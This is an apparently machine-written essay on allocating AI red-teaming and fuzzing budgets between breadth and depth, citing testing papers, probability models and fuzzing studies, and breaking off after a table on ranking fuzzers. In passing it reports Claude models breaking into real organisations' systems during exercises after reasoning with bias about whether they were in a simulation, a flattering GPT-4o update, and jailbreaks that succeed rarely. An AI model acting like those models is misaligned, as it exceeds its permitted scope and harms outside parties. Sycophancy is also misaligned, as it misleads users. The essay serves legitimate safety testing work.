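# Depth versus breadth in the search for unanticipated AI failures

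## What an unanticipated failure is, and what breadth and depth mean

Before a company releases an AI system, its staff and often some outside testers try to find out how the system can fail. They don't have enough time, money or computing power to test every possible situation. They can test very many situations briefly, which is breadth, or study a few closely, which is depth. The choice matters most for failures that nobody anticipated. A tester who already worries that a chatbot will explain how to make a poison can write a test for it. Unanticipated failures are harder to test for. *AI Assurance* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems in companies, describes them as failure modes that appear in no test suite "because no one thought to test for them".

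Testers now use programs for much of this search, including language models that write tests for other language models. Automation makes it easy to search broadly, but it is much less clear whether it leaves fewer unanticipated failures or makes the remaining ones harder to find.

### The parts of a test

In *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, Mughal and Bilal (2026) break every software test into an input, the program under test, its output, and the part that decides whether the output is correct. That last part is the judge, which software testers call the oracle. The generator produces the inputs. A person, a program or a language model can be the generator or the judge.

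*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a complaint from a user who asked OpenAI's ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete selected data under certain conditions. The request didn't make clear whether to clear some cells or remove whole rows. ChatGPT assumed whole rows and offered no backup, and the user ran the code and reported losing everything. Testing for this kind of failure requires a generator that writes ambiguous requests, the assistant to answer them, and a judge to evaluate the answers. The judge would catch this failure if it checked whether the assistant first asked what the user meant, but would miss it if it checked only whether the macro runs.

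The judge is usually the difficult part. Mughal and Bilal give the example of a function that identifies leap years. To test it on 1900, someone has to know that 1900 was not a leap year. For most real programs, nobody has the right answers in advance.

Looking for new failures requires deciding whether an output contains a failure and whether that failure is new. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) defines a function for each decision. For an output A and a record H of earlier failures, fail(A) equals 1 if the output contains a failure, and unseen(A, H) equals 1 if that failure differs from everything in the record. A test has found a new failure when fail(A) × unseen(A, H) = 1.

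This requires a rule for when two failures are the same, which Li and colleagues leave to the developer. One option is to call a failure new if the repairs made so far would not have prevented it. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, similarly define a "failure region" in ordinary software as the set of inputs that a single change to the program fixes. On either view, a hundred phrasings of the macro request that all lose the user's data are probably one failure mode. But Frankl and colleagues point out that a second debugging team, given the same program, might identify a different set of faults, so any count of failure modes depends partly on who is counting.

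An unanticipated failure is one whose trigger, kind or setting the testers had not thought of when they designed their tests. Li and colleagues' function records only whether a failure is unseen, meaning that no earlier test produced it. The developer may still have feared an unseen failure for years.

### Three ways to be unanticipated

A failure has an unknown trigger when testers know which behaviour they fear and have a judge for it, but do not know what sets it off. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a model that gives out instructions for making chlorine gas. Evaluation sets typically hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A model can therefore refuse every request in the test set and still comply with a phrasing that only turns up after release. Testing more inputs helps here,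 because the judge will recognise the failure once an input produces it.

They help much less when the kind of behaviour is unknown. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in late 2025, the model's use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the habit did not show up as a falling evaluation score or a spike in a training metric. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, OpenAI began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" a few times asked colleagues to include it in the check. A single use of the word is harmless, and a million extra test conversations would only have produced more uses that no judge was counting. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) describes the same limit in security testing. An automated tester can trigger an attack that gives an intruder extra privileges without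 detecting it, if no check recognises that kind of attack.

A failure that developers knew about but didn't test for can look to outsiders like an unknown kind. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that staff had been discussing this risk for a while and that the company's published rules discouraged the behaviour. No pre-launch evaluation tracked it. Because staff had already thought of this failure, the remedy of writing the missing test was comparatively simple.

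With an unknown setting, the fault lies in the environment, outside the system being tested. During cybersecurity exercises, several of Anthropic's Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access. In its first report, in July 2026, Anthropic traced the open internet connection to a misunderstanding with the partner that ran the evaluations with it.

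The setting does not excuse the models' behaviour, though. In a longer assessment that September, Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way about whether their surroundings were real, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It had seen milder versions of both behaviours before, but it had never tried an exercise that mixed signals of simulation and reality and had no solution inside the permitted scope. So a known kind of behaviour had appeared in a more severe form, in a setting nobody had planned. A single failure can be unanticipated in more than one way, so it helps to ask whether the testers failed to imagine the test's inputs, the judge's questions, or the surroundings.

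### Breadth, coverage and the senses of depth

Testers usually measure breadth by coverage, the share of some defined set that their tests have reached. For an ordinary program, the set might be its branches, the alternative paths through the code. For an AI system, people disagree about what the set should be. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes the main aim of red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws) as a comprehensive view of the system's "harm surface". It also reports the criticism that developers' categories of harm crowd out the ones users would name. Li and colleagues care instead about covering what people will actually do with the system after release. A test suite can cover one of these sets well and the other badly.

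In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take real past conversations and have a new model write the next reply. They argue that coverage then depends largely on having enough samples and an audit sensitive enough to find the misbehaviour in them. Sampling a wide range of behaviour therefore helps little if the audit can detect only a few kinds of failure.

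Depth means spending effort on few inputs, situations or hypotheses, each examined at length, and testers do this in several quite different ways.

The simplest way to search in depth is to repeat one input. A language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so a question that gets a safe answer 999 times may get a dangerous one on the next try. Jones and colleagues define an input's elicitation probability as the chance that one sampled response shows the behaviour being tested for. They found many queries with a probability above zero but under 1%, including jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals) that had seemed not to work. A tester who sends such a query once will nearly always record a pass.

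Depth can also mean a longer conversation or run. Sheahan describes ChatGPT ending almost every message over eight consecutive turns with the same offer to continue, instead of taking the obvious next step. Each message is fine by itself, so a judge that reads single replies has nothing to flag. The runs in which Claude models broke into real systems lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours each.

A tester can instead pursue one hypothesis. OpenAI's staff noticed that responses to users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. They compared training outputs with and without the creature words, and found that the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to be higher for outputs with those words in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. They then tracked the habit as it spread to responses without that personality.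 Further investigation found similar habits involving raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, so studying one oddity closely revealed several related ones that nobody had been looking for.

Finally, researchers can look inside the model, at the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos 5, which had repeatedly said it was in a simulation while it attacked real systems. The results weakly suggested that the model's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state. Researchers could not have obtained this evidence from the output alone, but it is hard to know how much to rely on it.

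### Why nobody can search language exhaustively

A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000<sup>20</sup>, or 10<sup>80</sup>, different twenty-word requests. A laboratory that ran ten billion tests a day would need 10<sup>70</sup> days to try them all. Most of these requests are gibberish, but keeping only one in a hundred billion billion still leaves 10<sup>60</sup>. Real conversations are far longer than twenty words, and the laboratory would have to test each input more than once.

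Engineers cannot test a bridge under every possible load. They test a few critical points and infer the rest, because a bridge responds smoothly to small changes in load. Böhme recounts an argument by the computer scientist John Rushby that software doesn't allow this inference. Software behaves discontinuously, so passing a test on one input is little evidence that it will pass on similar inputs. Böhme replies that statistics can estimate how often new behaviour will appear, even without assuming smoothness. These estimates don't show what the new behaviour will be.

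An "exhaustive coarse search" of language can therefore only mean listing categories, such as weapons, self-harm and fraud, and trying a few examples from each. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025), a paper on self-driving cars, uses the term "partition-based testing" for the general approach of dividing the space of inputs into parts and picking representatives from each. The search covers every category on the list, but it can miss a narrow failure within a category if none of the chosen examples trigger it, and it includes no examples of failures outside the categories.

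*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's safety framework 10% on this point. The framework promised red-teaming for "harmful, biased, or disallowed outputs", and the reviewers did not accept a search within preset categories as open-ended exploration. Removing the preset categories does not guarantee variety, however. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues note in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, a 2024 survey of the practice, that human testers with broad instructions and little time kept returning to the same risk area because harmful outputs were easy to get there.

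### Four methods of search

Fuzzing automatically tests a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to find crashes or other errors. According to Böhme, companies including Google, Microsoft and Mozilla were using it by 2018.

Automated red-teaming uses a program, usually a language model, to look for inputs that make an AI system misbehave. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026) credits Ethan Perez and colleagues with showing that language models could make other models behave in harmful ways that people would struggle to find by hand.

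In *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023) use "scenario generation" to mean turning a general description of a driving situation into concrete cases. For example, a description of a car doing 20 to 60 km/h in a city while a pedestrian crosses becomes a case with exact speeds for the car and the pedestrian. They reviewed 159 articles on such techniques and concluded that the generated scenarios did not meet the requirements of ISO 21448, a safety standard for automated driving.

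Hazard analysis is a structured study of how a system could cause harm, based on reasoning about its design instead of sampling its behaviour. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) explains that under ISO 21448, hazard analysis extends beyond electrical and electronic faults to poor performance, foreseeable misuse and badly designed controls.

### What it would mean to shrink the problem

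An automated search that finds ten thousand failures may do little to make a system more reliable. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) explains why, using an old study of nine large IBM software products. About a third of the observed faults each caused a failure, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year. Removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2, ten times as many. Frankl and colleagues also showed mathematically that, for some programs, the testing method that is best at finding failures does not produce the most reliable program, because the failures it finds are trivial.

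Failures differ in how much damage they do as well as in how often they occur. Suppose failure mode *i* occurs *f<sub>i</sub>* times a year in real use and does harm *s<sub>i</sub>* each time. The yearly harm still to come from unanticipated failures is the sum of *f<sub>i</sub>* × *s<sub>i</sub>* over every failure mode that the testers did not anticipate and nobody has repaired. Automation shrinks the problem if it lowers this sum more than the same effort would have if used another way. It leaves the problem unchanged if it mostly finds new phrasings of familiar failures, or rare faults of the 5,000-year kind.

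Nobody can measure the sum directly. ISO 21448 sets a similar goal, to minimise the set of scenarios that are both unknown and hazardous, but Birkemeyer and colleagues observe that the standard provides no way to determine how big that set is.

Automation worsens the problem if it makes the sum higher than it would otherwise have been, or makes the remaining failures harder to find. A repair can introduce a new fault or hide the symptom of an old one. Good results can also persuade people to stop looking, or to release a system they would have held back. Feffer and colleagues warn that red-teaming offered as an answer to every risk verges on "security theater". OpenAI's flattering update is close to an example of good results prompting a release. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it after good evaluation scores and a successful trial with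 a small number of users. The testers had not named the fault, so the company might have launched even without the good scores. But the scores gave it something measurable to weigh against the testers' impression, even though they didn't measure the fault.

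## Dividing a test budget between many inputs and close study of a few

Suppose a tester can collect 10,000 responses from a chatbot and wants to see a particular failure mode at least once. The tester could send 10,000 different requests once each, or 100 requests a hundred times each. Under a simple probability model, sending 10,000 different requests is the better choice. But the model omits several things that testers have to deal with, some of which make it better to repeat fewer requests.

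### The simplest model

Let *q* be the share of inputs that can trigger the failure, and let *p* be the elicitation probability of each of those inputs. A budget of *B* responses covers *n* inputs with *k* responses each, so *B* = *n* × *k*.

An input that can trigger the failure does so at least once in *k* responses with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. An input picked at random must also be one of the triggering inputs, so its chance is *q*(1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>). The chance that at least one of the *n* inputs produces the failure is therefore

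1 − (1 − *q*(1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>))<sup>*n*</sup>

The table applies this formula to a budget of 10,000 responses and two failures. One has few triggering inputs, which fail fairly often, and the other has many, which hardly ever fail.

| Responses per input (*k*) | Different inputs (*n*) | Chance of finding the failure if *q* = 0.001 and *p* = 0.1 | Chance of finding the failure if *q* = 0.1 and *p* = 0.001 |
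|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 63% | 63% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 48% | 63% |
| 100 | 100 | 9.5% | 62% |

If only one input in a thousand can trigger a failure, a tester who tries 100 inputs will usually miss every input that can, and repeating the harmless ones won't reveal it. If one input in ten can trigger it, about ten of the 100 can, and getting another response to one of those is almost as useful as trying a new input.

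One response per input is never the worse choice in this model, whatever *q* and *p* are. Let *X* be the chance that a single response to a randomly chosen input does not show the failure. *X* is 1 − *p* for a triggering input and 1 for any other. If the tester sends *k* different inputs, the chance that all *k* responses miss the failure is the average of *X*, raised to the power *k*. If the tester sends one input *k* times, it is the average of *X*<sup>*k*</sup>. The curve *x*<sup>*k*</sup> bends upwards, and for any such curve Jensen's inequality gives

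average of *X*<sup>*k*</sup> ≥ (average of *X*)<sup>*k*</sup>

So repeats miss the failure at least as often as new inputs do. The proof still works if some triggering inputs cause it more often than others.

A tester who follows this rule learns little about any failure that turns up. Both failures in the table appear about once in 10,000 single responses. To tell them apart, the tester has to rerun the input that produced the failure.

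The model also assumes that responses are independent. Böhme distinguishes results that vary by chance from results that vary because an earlier run changed something. If an AI agent deletes a file in its first run, it faces a different task in its second. Böhme's remedy is to restore the whole system, including the operating system, to exactly the same state before every run.

### What reverses the result

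Some failures appear only in long conversations. Suppose a chatbot starts to encourage a user's delusions only at the twentieth turn. In one-turn tests *p* is zero, so 10,000 of them will find nothing. The same number of responses could instead make up 500 conversations of twenty turns. If one such conversation in 200 shows the failure, the tester has about a 92% chance of finding it. The rule against repeats still holds for whole conversations, so 500 different ones are at least as good as 50 run ten times each. But the tester has to guess how long the conversations need to be, because all 500 would miss a failure that begins at turn twenty-five.

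A new input can also take more work than another response to an existing one. A one-line question takes almost no work to write, while a test for a coding agent may need realistic files, working accounts and a plausible task. Suppose preparing each new input uses as much of the budget as 20 responses. The budget then covers 10,000 / (20 + *k*) inputs. Taking one response per input finds the failure with *q* = 0.001 and *p* = 0.1 only about 5% of the time. The best choice, about 15 responses per input, finds it about 20% of the time.

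Letting early results guide later tests makes the biggest difference. If a failure has *q* = 0.002 and *p* = 0.01, using all 10,000 responses on different inputs finds it about 18% of the time. This value of *p* is realistic, given how many queries Jones and colleagues found with elicitation probabilities below 1%.

Now suppose that some responses show a weak sign of trouble even when they don't show the failure itself. The model might half-comply with a dangerous request, for example, or give a strange reason for refusing. Half of the triggering inputs produce the sign, and so do 1% of the others. The tester splits the budget into two stages:

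1. The tester sends 5,000 different inputs once each. About 10 of them can trigger the failure, and about 5 of those show the sign. So do about 50 of the harmless inputs.
2. The tester spends the other 5,000 responses on these 55 or so suspicious inputs, which allows about 91 repeats of each. A triggering input fails at least once in 91 responses about 60% of the time.

The tester can expect about five of the 55 suspicious inputs to be triggering inputs, each with a 60% chance of revealing the failure, and so finds it about 95% of the time. The other 50 or so are false alarms, but the share of triggering inputs is about 9% among inputs that show the sign, up from 0.2% overall.

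The split between the stages matters less than how well the sign distinguishes triggering inputs from harmless ones. The tester finds the failure about 86% of the time with a fifth of the budget used for the sweep, and about 91% of the time with 70% used for it. If 10% of harmless inputs show the sign instead of 1%, the chance of finding the failure falls to about 44%. If the sign appears in 1% of both triggering and harmless inputs, the chance is about 15%, slightly lower than with a plain sweep. In the worst case, triggering inputs never show the sign, so the second stage never finds the failure and the chance is 9.5%.

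Given these numbers, two-stage search is probably worthwhile even for a tester who doubts that the sign is reliable. But it is hard to decide what counts as a sign. When the kind of failure is unknown, the first stage has to pick out responses that are merely odd, as the OpenAI researcher did after noticing a few goblins.

### Random testing against partition testing

Software testers spent decades on the similar question of whether to pick inputs at random from everything a program accepts or to use partition testing, which divides those inputs into parts. AI developers make the same kind of division when they list categories of harm.

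Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, trace the argument over random testing to two books from the late 1970s. Glenford Myers called it "probably the poorest" way to design test cases, while Thayer and colleagues recommended it for a program's final tests. In 1984 Duran and Ntafos used simulations to compare random testing with partition testing. They divided each simulated program's inputs into 25 or 50 parts. Each part had a 2% chance of failing on more than 98% of its inputs, and otherwise failed on less than 4.9% of them. Partition testing drew one input from each part, while random testing drew the same total number from the full set of inputs.

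In simulations, partition testing was only slightly more effective than random testing. In one case, 32 random tests did as well as 25 partition tests, so random testing was the better choice if dividing up the inputs took more effort than running seven extra tests. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, found this so counterintuitive that they reran the simulations with many other settings. Random testing was always at least 80% as effective as partition testing.

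Hamlet and Taylor then changed the model so that the faultiest parts tended to be those that random inputs rarely reached. This widened the gap between partition testing and random testing. In one set of runs, partition testing found a failure 71% of the time and random testing 48%. They concluded that partition testing has an advantage only when it puts more tests where failures are likely. Making the parts more uniform, so that all the inputs in a part pass or fail together, helped much less than earlier researchers had thought.

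Weyuker and Jeng (1991) studied the same question mathematically in *Analyzing partition testing strategies* and showed that partition testing can be better than random testing, equally good or worse. For example, suppose a program accepts 1,000 inputs, and a tester divides them into parts of 10 and 990 and runs five tests on each part. If all 10 inputs in the small part fail, the tester is certain to find a failure, while ten random tests would find one only about 10% of the time. But if the small part is sound and a tenth of the large part fails, the partition tester succeeds 41% of the time and the random tester 65%, because half of the partition tester's budget goes to a part with no failures.

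An AI developer who gives every category of harm the same number of tests is taking this gamble, which succeeds if the small categories contain the failures. A safe alternative is to give each part tests in proportion to its size. Chen and Yu proved that, under certain conditions, only this allocation does at least as well as random testing no matter where the failures are. *On the Effectiveness of Test Case Allocation Schemes in Partition Testing* (Chan, Chen and Tse, 1997) gives the example of two parts with 64 and 36 inputs. Ten tests should split 6.4 to 3.6, which in practice means six and four or seven and three. But in the program with 1,000 inputs, the small part's proportional share is a tenth of one test, so the tester would usually skip it and lose the large gain.

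Weyuker and Jeng also found that when a tester plans several tests for one part, dividing it into equal pieces and testing each piece once never lowers the chance of finding a failure. This is close to the rule of one response per input, and the reason is similar, since spreading the tests out avoids running several of them in the same place.

*A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998) concludes that some earlier findings about the inefficiency of partition testing were wrong. Even Hamlet and Taylor, who had criticized partition testing, considered it essential for finding catastrophic failures, which may be too rare for random tests to find before users do.

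They also proposed improving it with "suspicion testing". The tester runs extra tests on the parts of a program that seem most likely to fail, such as code by the project's least experienced programmer, code that changed late in the design, or code that a designer feels uneasy about. A suspect routine might get 5*N* random tests where *N* would normally be enough. This resembles the second stage of a two-stage search, except that the signs of likely failure come from the program's history and the tester has them before running any tests.

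Testers can concentrate too heavily on the parts they suspect. Most of these comparisons score a method by its chance of finding at least one failure. Chan and colleagues point out that a tester who knew which part had the highest failure rate would get the best score by putting every test there. That tester would never find a fault anywhere else. This is a serious flaw in the score for someone looking for unanticipated failures, because the suspect parts are the ones people have already thought about.

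### How much a cleverer test may cost

Random testing can find a failure sooner than a method that needs far fewer tests, because each random test takes so little time. In a talk for Never Work in Theory, Marcel Böhme describes a program that reads four characters and crashes if they spell "bad!". A tool that analyses the program's branches needs about three tests to find the crash. A random tester needs about four billion, but Böhme's computer generates those in 6.3 seconds. The analysis tool is faster only if it takes less than about two seconds per test.

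Böhme and Paul (2015), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, work out a general limit. They divide a program's inputs into *m* parts, so that either every input in a part reveals the same error or none does. An ideal systematic tester tests each part exactly once, and each test takes as long as *c* random ones. A random tester tests some parts repeatedly and misses others. The goal is to test parts that together contain a share *x* of all inputs.

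The calculation is easy when the parts are the same size. The systematic tester has to test *xm* parts, at a total cost of *xmc*. After *t* tests, the random tester has reached a share of about 1 − *e*<sup>−*t*/*m*</sup>, and so needs about −*m* ln(1 − *x*) tests to reach *x*. The two costs are equal when

*c* = −ln(1 − *x*) / *x*

This gives about 2.6 for 90% of inputs and 4.65 for 99%. If a systematic test takes longer than that, the random tester reaches the same coverage first on average.

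For parts of any size, Böhme and Paul show that a systematic test can take at most 1 / (*ex* − *ex*<sup>2</sup>) times as long as a random one before random testing becomes more efficient, where *x* is the share of inputs to be covered and *e* is about 2.718. The limit is about 4.1 for 90% of inputs and 37 for 99%. This limit is generous. When they simulated programs with 1,000 parts and four different distributions of size, the limit for 99% of inputs was never above seven. An AI developer faces the same kind of trade-off when choosing between a cheap red-teaming model and a more skilful, expensive one.

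The result changes if the goal is to find as many errors as possible and most errors are in very small parts of the input space. In one simulation, most parts each contained less than a millionth of the inputs, and random testing found fewer than 3 of the 20 errors in 10,000 tests. A systematic test could take up to 100 times as long as a random one, and systematic testing would still find as many errors in the same total time.

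This second goal better suits a search for unanticipated failures. A tester can cover 99% of inputs and still miss most of the failure modes, if those modes are in the last 1%. These failures may still occur often, because a chatbot that answers a billion queries a day will receive a one-in-a-million kind of query about a thousand times daily.

Böhme and Paul suggest starting with random tests, which quickly reach the large parts, and switching to systematic ones when the expected wait for the next new part exceeds *c*. With equal parts and *c* = 5, the switch comes after random testing has reached 80% of the parts. In their simulations, this hybrid did about as well as the better of the two methods, and often beat both. The tester switches when random tests rarely reach new parts, so the method doesn't depend on seeing signs of trouble.

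The limits on *c* favor systematic testing because they assume the tester knows in advance where the parts begin and end, which no real tester does. Real systematic methods also tend to slow down as they go, because they cover the easy parts first. Böhme and Paul assume that an input either always fails or never does. With a language model, the same input can fail on some runs and not others, so a tester who tests each part once would miss most failures with an elicitation probability of 1%.

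### An experiment with human bug hunters

People who look for security flaws often choose one program and study it for weeks. In *The Industrial Age of Hacking*, Nosco, Marrero and colleagues (2020) tested whether trying many programs briefly works better. They recruited twelve staff from US Cyber Command and divided them into two teams of six with similar experience. After a day of training, one team worked depth-first for four days while the other worked breadth-first, and then the teams swapped for another four days.

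Both teams searched a four-year-old version of OpenWrt, an open-source operating system for network routers. The depth-first team had two targets, both services that listen for network connections by default. The breadth-first team could choose from about 1,000 other software packages. Its leader encouraged members to give up quickly and to pick targets they could handle in two hours.

The teams mostly produced harnesses, which are code that feeds a fuzzer's inputs into a program. The researchers then ran every harness three times for 24 hours each and counted the distinct bugs.

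| Team and strategy | Harnesses | Bugs in each of the three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Team A, depth-first (week 1) | 8 | 3, 2, 3 |
| Team A, breadth-first (week 2) | 42 | 31, 23, 40 |
| Team B, breadth-first (week 1) | 61 | 42, 49, 40 |
| Team B, depth-first (week 2) | 12 | 4, 4, 4 |

Each team found about eleven times as many bugs when it worked breadth-first. It built about five times as many harnesses and found roughly twice as many bugs with each. The bugs were also more serious. Both breadth-first sessions, but neither depth-first session, found flaws that let a program write outside its allotted memory, which attackers can often exploit.

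The statistics are weaker than the table suggests. Nosco and colleagues set a significance threshold of 0.020, and none of their three comparisons passed it, with *p*-values of 0.032, 0.032 and 0.038. Breadth-first won every time, but no comparison of three runs against three could have passed on the test they used. Pooling both teams gave a *p*-value of 0.002, but the pooled test treats twelve fuzzing runs as independent evidence when they came from only two teams. The two team leaders were also investigators on the study, and the investigators preferred the breadth-first strategy from the start, although they tried not to let this affect their work.

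The unequal targets are a bigger problem, because a thousand packages contain more bugs than two services, and the two services were harder than the average package. Nosco and colleagues accept this and reply that it is the point, since real software has bugs in many places and committing to one program is a hard way to find them. That is a good reply for someone who wants as many bugs as possible from anywhere, but it is less convincing for a company that has to make one particular product safe. An AI developer can't skip its own model just because another one is easier to break. It can only skip areas of its model's behaviour, and the areas that are slow to test may contain the worst failures.

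The experiment was also unlikely to show the benefits of depth. Nosco and colleagues mention that Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for unknown flaws, found 26 bugs in Apple's Safari browser over a year, using tools it had built. Four days is hardly enough for that kind of work. Nosco and colleagues also counted bugs only by running the harnesses, so their results would not have included a flaw that someone spotted by reading the code if it caused no crash.

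Still, the experiment showed what goes wrong when a team of mixed experience searches in depth. The less experienced members found useful information online at first, then contributed much less for the rest of the week. Others spent so long on one complex component that they ignored the rest of the program. AI agents that audit other models can similarly get stuck on an early hypothesis. Team members also kept working by hand on problems that the fuzzer might have solved overnight.

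Nosco and colleagues recommend a two-stage search. Novices do the simplest possible work on each target, write down what stopped them, and pass the difficult targets to more skilled colleagues. The most skilled hackers work only on targets that are especially important or show clear signs of bugs that nobody else has managed to exploit. The experiment doesn't show how much the later work adds, because its counts combine the bugs that novices found alone with those found after a handover.

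## What fuzzing shows about the returns from a wider search

The breadth-first teams in that experiment left most of the searching to fuzzers. Fuzzing is among the widest searches of any kind. By 2020, Google had been fuzzing its own software and open-source projects for over three years on more than 25,000 machines, and had found about 16,000 bugs in Chrome alone. Researchers therefore have good data on what extra breadth achieves.

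### How a coverage-guided fuzzer works

Böhme's program that crashes on "bad!" takes about four billion purely random tries to crash. Most modern fuzzers do far better by using coverage as a guide. Ding and Le Goues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, set out the procedure:

1. The tester supplies a pool of sample inputs, such as a few valid image files.
2. The fuzzer picks an input from the pool and changes it slightly, for example by flipping one bit.
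3. It runs the program on the changed input and records which parts of the code ran.
4. If the program crashes or shows another error, the fuzzer reports the input.
5. If there is no error but the input reached code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer adds it to the pool.
6. The fuzzer goes back to the pool for another input until time runs out.

Keeping inputs that reach new code lets the fuzzer build on partial progress. Suppose the program checks the four characters of "bad!" one at a time. An input that starts with "b" reaches the second check, so the fuzzer keeps it and can then find one that starts with "ba". If the fuzzer always works from its best input and changes one random character to one of 256 values, each step takes about 1,000 tries, and the whole word takes about 4,000.

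This works only if the program gives some sign of partial progress. A PNG image must start with a particular sequence of eight bytes. Hazimeh (2024) notes in *To Infinity, and Beyond (Coverage)* that a fuzzer has one chance in 2<sup>64</sup> of guessing all eight at once. Some tools therefore rewrite the program to compare one byte at a time.

Crashes make failures unusually easy to detect. The operating system stops a program that tries to use memory it isn't allowed to access, so testers don't need to know the correct output. Some memory errors don't cause a crash, but testers catch many of these with sanitizers, which check memory accesses while the program runs. Each report includes the input that caused the error, so a developer can usually confirm the error by running the program on that input again.

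But this check detects only certain kinds of failure. Hazimeh describes a bug in libpng, an image library, that can produce two different sizes for the same colour table. The program keeps running normally, and a sanitizer has no rule that the sizes should match. Ding and Le Goues examined 23,907 bugs found by OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source projects. About half mainly made programs stop or run out of time or memory. Only 2% were buffer overflow writes, which can let an attacker run code. So fuzzing mostly finds new ways to trigger kinds of failure that testers already know about.

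### What more machines achieve

In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) measured how the number of bugs found grows with computing power. They ran two popular fuzzers, LibFuzzer and AFL, on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They simulated using more machines by rescaling time, so a bug found after two hours on one machine counted as found after one hour on two machines.

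More machines can find the same bugs much faster. One machine took almost six hours to make 166 of the fuzzing runs crash, and 512 machines would take less than a minute. But each additional bug found in the same time required multiplying the number of machines. Böhme and Falk give the example of a company that has stopped finding bugs with 25,000 machines, then switches to 2.5 million for a month and finds five critical bugs. Once the company has fixed those, an attacker with 250 million machines would find at most about five more in a month.

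This pattern appears when some bugs are much rarer than others. Suppose a program has six bugs. One input in 1,000 triggers the most common, and each of the others is ten times rarer than the one before. The table shows the chance that random testing finds each bug.

| Inputs tried | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 million | Expected bugs found |
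|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 2.7 |
| 1 million | 100% | 100% | 100% | 63% | 10% | 1% | 3.7 |
| 10 million | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 63% | 10% | 4.7 |

Testing ten times as many inputs finds one more bug on average, whereas using ten machines to find the same 3.7 bugs takes a tenth of the time.

The value of each dollar spent on testing falls even faster than the number of new bugs it finds. Each step in the table costs ten times as much as the one before, and the extra bug it finds is ten times rarer. If bugs were as common in real use as in testing, and all did equal harm, a dollar spent on one step would prevent about a hundredth as much harm as a dollar spent on the step before. Either assumption could be wrong, because attackers deliberately look for rare inputs and a rare bug can be the most damaging one.

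The pattern depends on how widely the frequencies vary. If each of the six bugs appeared once per million inputs on average, going from 100,000 inputs to a million would raise the expected number found from about 0.6 to 3.8. Böhme and Falk acknowledge that their rule fails when all bugs are equally likely or when only one is left. They also assume that machines share every useful input instantly. In a preliminary test, 32 coverage-guided fuzzers that didn't share inputs scaled hardly better than 32 unguided ones.

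Progress can also be less regular than the rule suggests. On Wireshark, a network analysis program, 64 simulated machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did. On libxml2, which reads XML files, coverage rose unexpectedly late in the run. Böhme and Falk extended that run to three months and found two phases of steady growth. Ding and Le Goues similarly found long quiet periods in OSS-Fuzz with occasional bursts of new bugs. A search that has stopped finding anything may therefore need only one lucky input to reach a new area of the program.

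*ToFu* (2026), which describes a fuzzer for the software tools that language models call, gives an example of diminishing returns. The fuzzer found 231 of its 253 confirmed bugs within a budget of 60 seconds per tool, and the other 22 took between 111 seconds and 70 minutes. In eight 24-hour runs, coverage stopped growing after about an hour. The researchers concluded that the fuzzer was limited mainly by its difficulty reaching the tools' internal logic, which more time would not fix.

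### Coverage as a guide and as a score

A fuzzer can't find a bug in code it never runs, so low coverage is a useful warning. In December 2024 a researcher at GitHub found 29 new vulnerabilities in GStreamer, a media framework that OSS-Fuzz had tested for seven years. According to GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing*, the fuzzing covered only about 19% of GStreamer's code.

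A higher coverage figure can be misleading if the code it measures leaves something out. Poppler, a library for displaying PDF files, had coverage of about 60%. Evince, a document viewer that uses Poppler, also relies on a library for an older file format called DjVu. OSS-Fuzz didn't test that library, and the researcher found a critical vulnerability there that better coverage of Poppler would not have revealed.

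Coverage is also a common way to compare fuzzers. Madadi, Lee and colleagues (*In Bugs We Trust?*, 2026) tested whether coverage ranks fuzzers more consistently than bug counts do. They ran eight or nine fuzzers 20 times for 23 hours on each program in two test collections, FuzzBench and Magma. They then repeatedly split each collection into random halves and scored how well the rankings from the two halves agreed, with 1 meaning identical rankings and 0 meaning unrelated ones.

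| Rankings compared | FuzzBench | Magma |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage on both halves | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Bugs on both halves | 0.37 | 0.60 |
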